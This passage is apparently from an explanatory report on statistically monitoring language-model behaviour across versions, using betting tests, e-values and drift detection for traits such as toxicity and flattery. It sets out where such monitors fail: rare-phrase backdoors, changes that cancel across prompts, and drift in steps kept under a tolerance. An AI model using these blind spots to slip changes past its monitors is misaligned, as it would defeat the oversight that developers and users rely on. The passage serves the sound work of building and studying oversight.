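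When they compared each original model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5%. In a separate run, they repeated an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every batch of 25 prompts. It gave false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two of the three models, while the betting test gave them in 4.2% of runs for one model and in none for the others. With 24 runs per model, the totals are only four false alarms and one, so the theorem is a better reason to trust the betting test than this comparison.

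To choose a tolerance, they measured how far harmless changes move the scores. Changing Llama's sampling settings moved the toxicity scores by 0.0038. With that as the tolerance, the test flagged all five copies of Llama that they had trained on unrelated tasks such as translation and writing code. All five had become more toxic on average. As they raised the tolerance towards 0.076, the distance between the original Llama and a version that someone had trained to refuse less, the test flagged the copies less often. One of the five copies, trained partly on describing code and detecting stereotypes, was further from the original than that version was.

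A translation experiment shows how much the test's result depends on the reference used to set the tolerance. Adding worked examples to the prompt shifted the 8B Llama model's translation scores by 0.0072. With that shift as the tolerance, the test distinguished the model from Aya‑23‑8B, a much better translator, in nearly every run after 100 prompts. For the 70B Llama model, adding examples shifted the scores by 0.0604. With that tolerance, the test did not detect the model's replacement by the larger Aya in up to 600 prompts, although the average translation score rose by half.

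The estimated distances also kept growing as the network received more data, so a tolerance depends on how many replies are used to estimate it. That number should be about the same as the number of replies in the test.

The test detects only changes in the score that the analyst chose. With a toxicity scorer, flattery could rise from 5% to 100% without triggering an alarm if compliments and neutral openings get the same toxicity scores. Because φ receives scores and not prompts, the test also misses changes that cancel out across prompts, as in the earlier example where flattery rose on half the prompts and fell on the rest. The test compares whole distributions of scores, so it can detect a few very toxic replies even if the average stays the same. Richter and colleagues say it isn't designed for highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a rare phrase triggers.

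### Monitoring without a fixed end

Once a snapshot is in service, someone may want to check it every hour, but repeating an ordinary test that often gives far too many false alarms. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeated a z-test on recent scores at every new observation, in streams where nothing changed. The z-test gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from another. A betting-based test on the same observations gave a false alarm in about 3% of streams.

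The gambler's wealth is an e‑process, a running measure of evidence that the analyst can check at any time. It is built from e‑values, which the previous section introduced. A calibrator can also produce e‑values from the p‑values of existing tests. According to *Online monotone density estimation and log-optimal calibration* (2026), a calibrator can be any function that never increases with p and has an area of at most 1 under it between 0 and 1. One such function is 1/(2√p). It turns a p‑value of 0.1 into an e‑value of 1.58, which is weak evidence, but seven such e‑values multiply to about 25, which would raise the alarm.

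Li's method tests whether falling scores come from the model or from the judge. The judge regularly rescores a fixed set of replies that people have labelled, so only a change in the judge can move their scores. In one test, Li switched to a different judge, which shifted average scores by at most 0.07. On one dataset, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs when the judge had 200 labelled replies and rescored one after every fifth item, but in only 4 of 60 with 50 replies and one rescoring per 20 items. When Li told the judge to score more strictly, which made the model seem worse, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

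*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system for monitoring live services. Every few hours, it sends 800 short requests from a fixed list of prompts and embeds the first token of each reply. It computes each prompt's energy distance from a baseline sample, adds up the distances, and gets a p-value by shuffling replies within prompts. It then accumulates the evidence with e-value methods. After an alarm, the latest sample becomes the new baseline.

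In trials on the researchers' own server, the system detected a different model family, a new version, different serving software and lower-precision weights in the first sample after each change. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 samples, or 14,400 requests. The system raised no false alarms, though the trials covered only a handful of changes. In November 2025, it was also used on live services running the open model Kimi K2. Nearly every sample from the provider DeepInfra raised an alarm, while samples from Moonshot, the model's developer, raised none. When the system flagged a change at another provider, Parasail, the company confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed.

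Stability Monitor tests for exact equality, which suits a service that is supposed to stay the same, but it would flag nearly every deliberate update. It uses only first tokens, so it could detect an opening compliment that begins with "Great", but not a compliment at the end of a reply or a change in the advice.

Multiplying e‑values is safe only if each one averages at most 1 given everything that came before. Sharing one baseline sample across comparisons can break this condition. If that sample happens to be unusual, every later sample will look different from it, and multiplying the e‑values counts the same accident repeatedly. Leshin and colleagues don't specify how they combine the evidence. Drawing a new sample from the older snapshot for each comparison avoids the problem, if that snapshot is still available.

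A change that comes late takes longer to detect. With a tolerance of 0.01, 500 rounds without a change reduce the gambler's wealth to about 0.007, and growing from there to 20 takes more than two and a half times as long as growing from 1. The usual remedy is to reset the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) discusses methods of this family, called e‑detectors, and notes that older change detectors need a known or simple distribution before the change, which free-text replies don't have. Resetting weakens the guarantee, because a threshold of 20 then ensures only that false alarms come at least 20 rounds apart on average, so the analyst would need a threshold in the thousands.

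### Drift in small steps

Suppose the share of flattering replies rises by two percentage points at each of ten updates, from 5% to 25%. With 200 replies from each snapshot, the expected z is about 0.8 for the first step and 0.5 for the last. A one-sided 5% test would therefore detect any given step only 12% to 21% of the time. Comparing the first snapshot with the last gives an expected z of about 5.8, so the same test would almost certainly detect the total rise.

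More replies would make each step detectable, but every step would still pass a five-point tolerance because each is smaller than that. The developer would have followed the rule at every update and still approved a fivefold rise in flattery. Each new snapshot therefore needs two comparisons, one with its predecessor and one with a fixed early snapshot, and the second needs its own tolerance. If that tolerance is also five points, the second comparison has about a 50% chance of flagging the rise at the fifth update and a 96% chance at the eighth.

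It might seem enough to add up the differences between neighbours. This gives a safe upper limit only for measures that obey the triangle inequality, which says that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. In the drift example, with a perfect measure of flattery, the sums come out as follows:

| Measure | Ten steps added up | First snapshot against last |
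|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Square root of MMD | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| MMD, as a squared distance | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| KL divergence, older to newer | 0.018 | 0.144 |

The sum of the KL divergences is an eighth of the true total. The inequality holds for TV, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the Wasserstein distance, and the square roots of MMD and of the energy and Fréchet distances as defined earlier. It also holds for the distance in Richter and colleagues' test, as they point out. It doesn't hold for the squared versions or for 1 minus a MAUVE score, and judges' win rates aren't distances.

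Even where the inequality holds, the sum of the steps can be far larger than the total change. If one update raises flattery by 0.10 and the next removes that increase, the steps add up to 0.20 but the total change is zero. Noise in the estimates also adds up, so the direct comparison is still necessary.

The snapshots in between help detect a steady trend. A straight line fitted to the flattery rates of all eleven snapshots would have a slope with a z of about 8.5, compared with 5.8 for the two ends alone, because it uses all 2,200 replies. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) runs a trend test on 22 model versions from six families. It computes the rank correlation between a version's place in the series and a measured property, then shuffles the order of the versions to see how often a random order gives a correlation at least as strong. The consistency of the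 models' positions rose with version number in all six families, with a p‑value of 0.029. A family of four versions has only 24 possible orders, so on its own it can't give a one-sided p‑value below 0.04. A trend test is also a poor way to find a sudden jump that a later update reverses.

Each comparison should include new replies from the early snapshot, if the provider still offers it, because the stored replies also reflect the state of the service when they were collected. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a Claude model's behaviour had changed under the same identifier, which Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot. At the same low-effort setting, the share of runs in which the model reasoned before answering fell from 59% to zero. One component of the bias under study halved while a related one stayed exactly the same, so an overall score could have hidden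 the change.

### Many traits and many updates

An analyst who tests 20 traits at each of 12 updates runs 240 tests. At the 5% level, an average of 12 tests will give false alarms if nothing changes. That average holds even when traits are related, as flattery and warmth probably are. But the false alarms then tend to come in clusters, which makes them look more convincing. Also comparing each snapshot with a fixed early one nearly doubles the number of tests.

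The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 240 tests then has to reach a p‑value of about 0.0002, and the chance of even one false alarm over the whole series is at most 5%. But detecting the rise in flattery from 5% to 15% with 80% power then takes about 335 replies from each snapshot instead of 110. The larger sample seems worthwhile when an alarm would stop a release.

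If an alarm only means that someone will read some replies, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure from the previous section is a reasonable alternative. Applied to the 20 traits at each update with a limit of 5%, it gives a false alarm at no more than one update in 20 when nothing has changed, at least if the traits are independent. That is an average of at most 0.6 false alarms over 12 updates, counting each update once.

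With e‑values, the analyst raises the threshold instead. For 20 traits, the alarm goes off when a trait's wealth reaches 400 rather than 20, which takes about twice as many rounds because wealth grows exponentially. Li does this for five scoring criteria and six topics, with a 10% risk of a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 300. Splitting by topic was worth the higher threshold there, because when Li lowered the quality of replies on only one topic, a monitor that pooled all the topics never detected a mild drop, while the separate monitors could. Another option is to average the 20 traits' wealth and keep the threshold at 20. The average reaches 20 no later than any single trait reaches 400, but it doesn't identify which trait changed.

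Retesting often requires fewer replies than a strict threshold. The analyst tests every trait at the 5% level, then collects new replies for the flagged traits and tests those again. Of the 12 expected false alarms, an average of 0.6 would be flagged again. If each test detects a real change 80% of the time, both would detect it only 64% of the time, so the second sample should be larger than the first.
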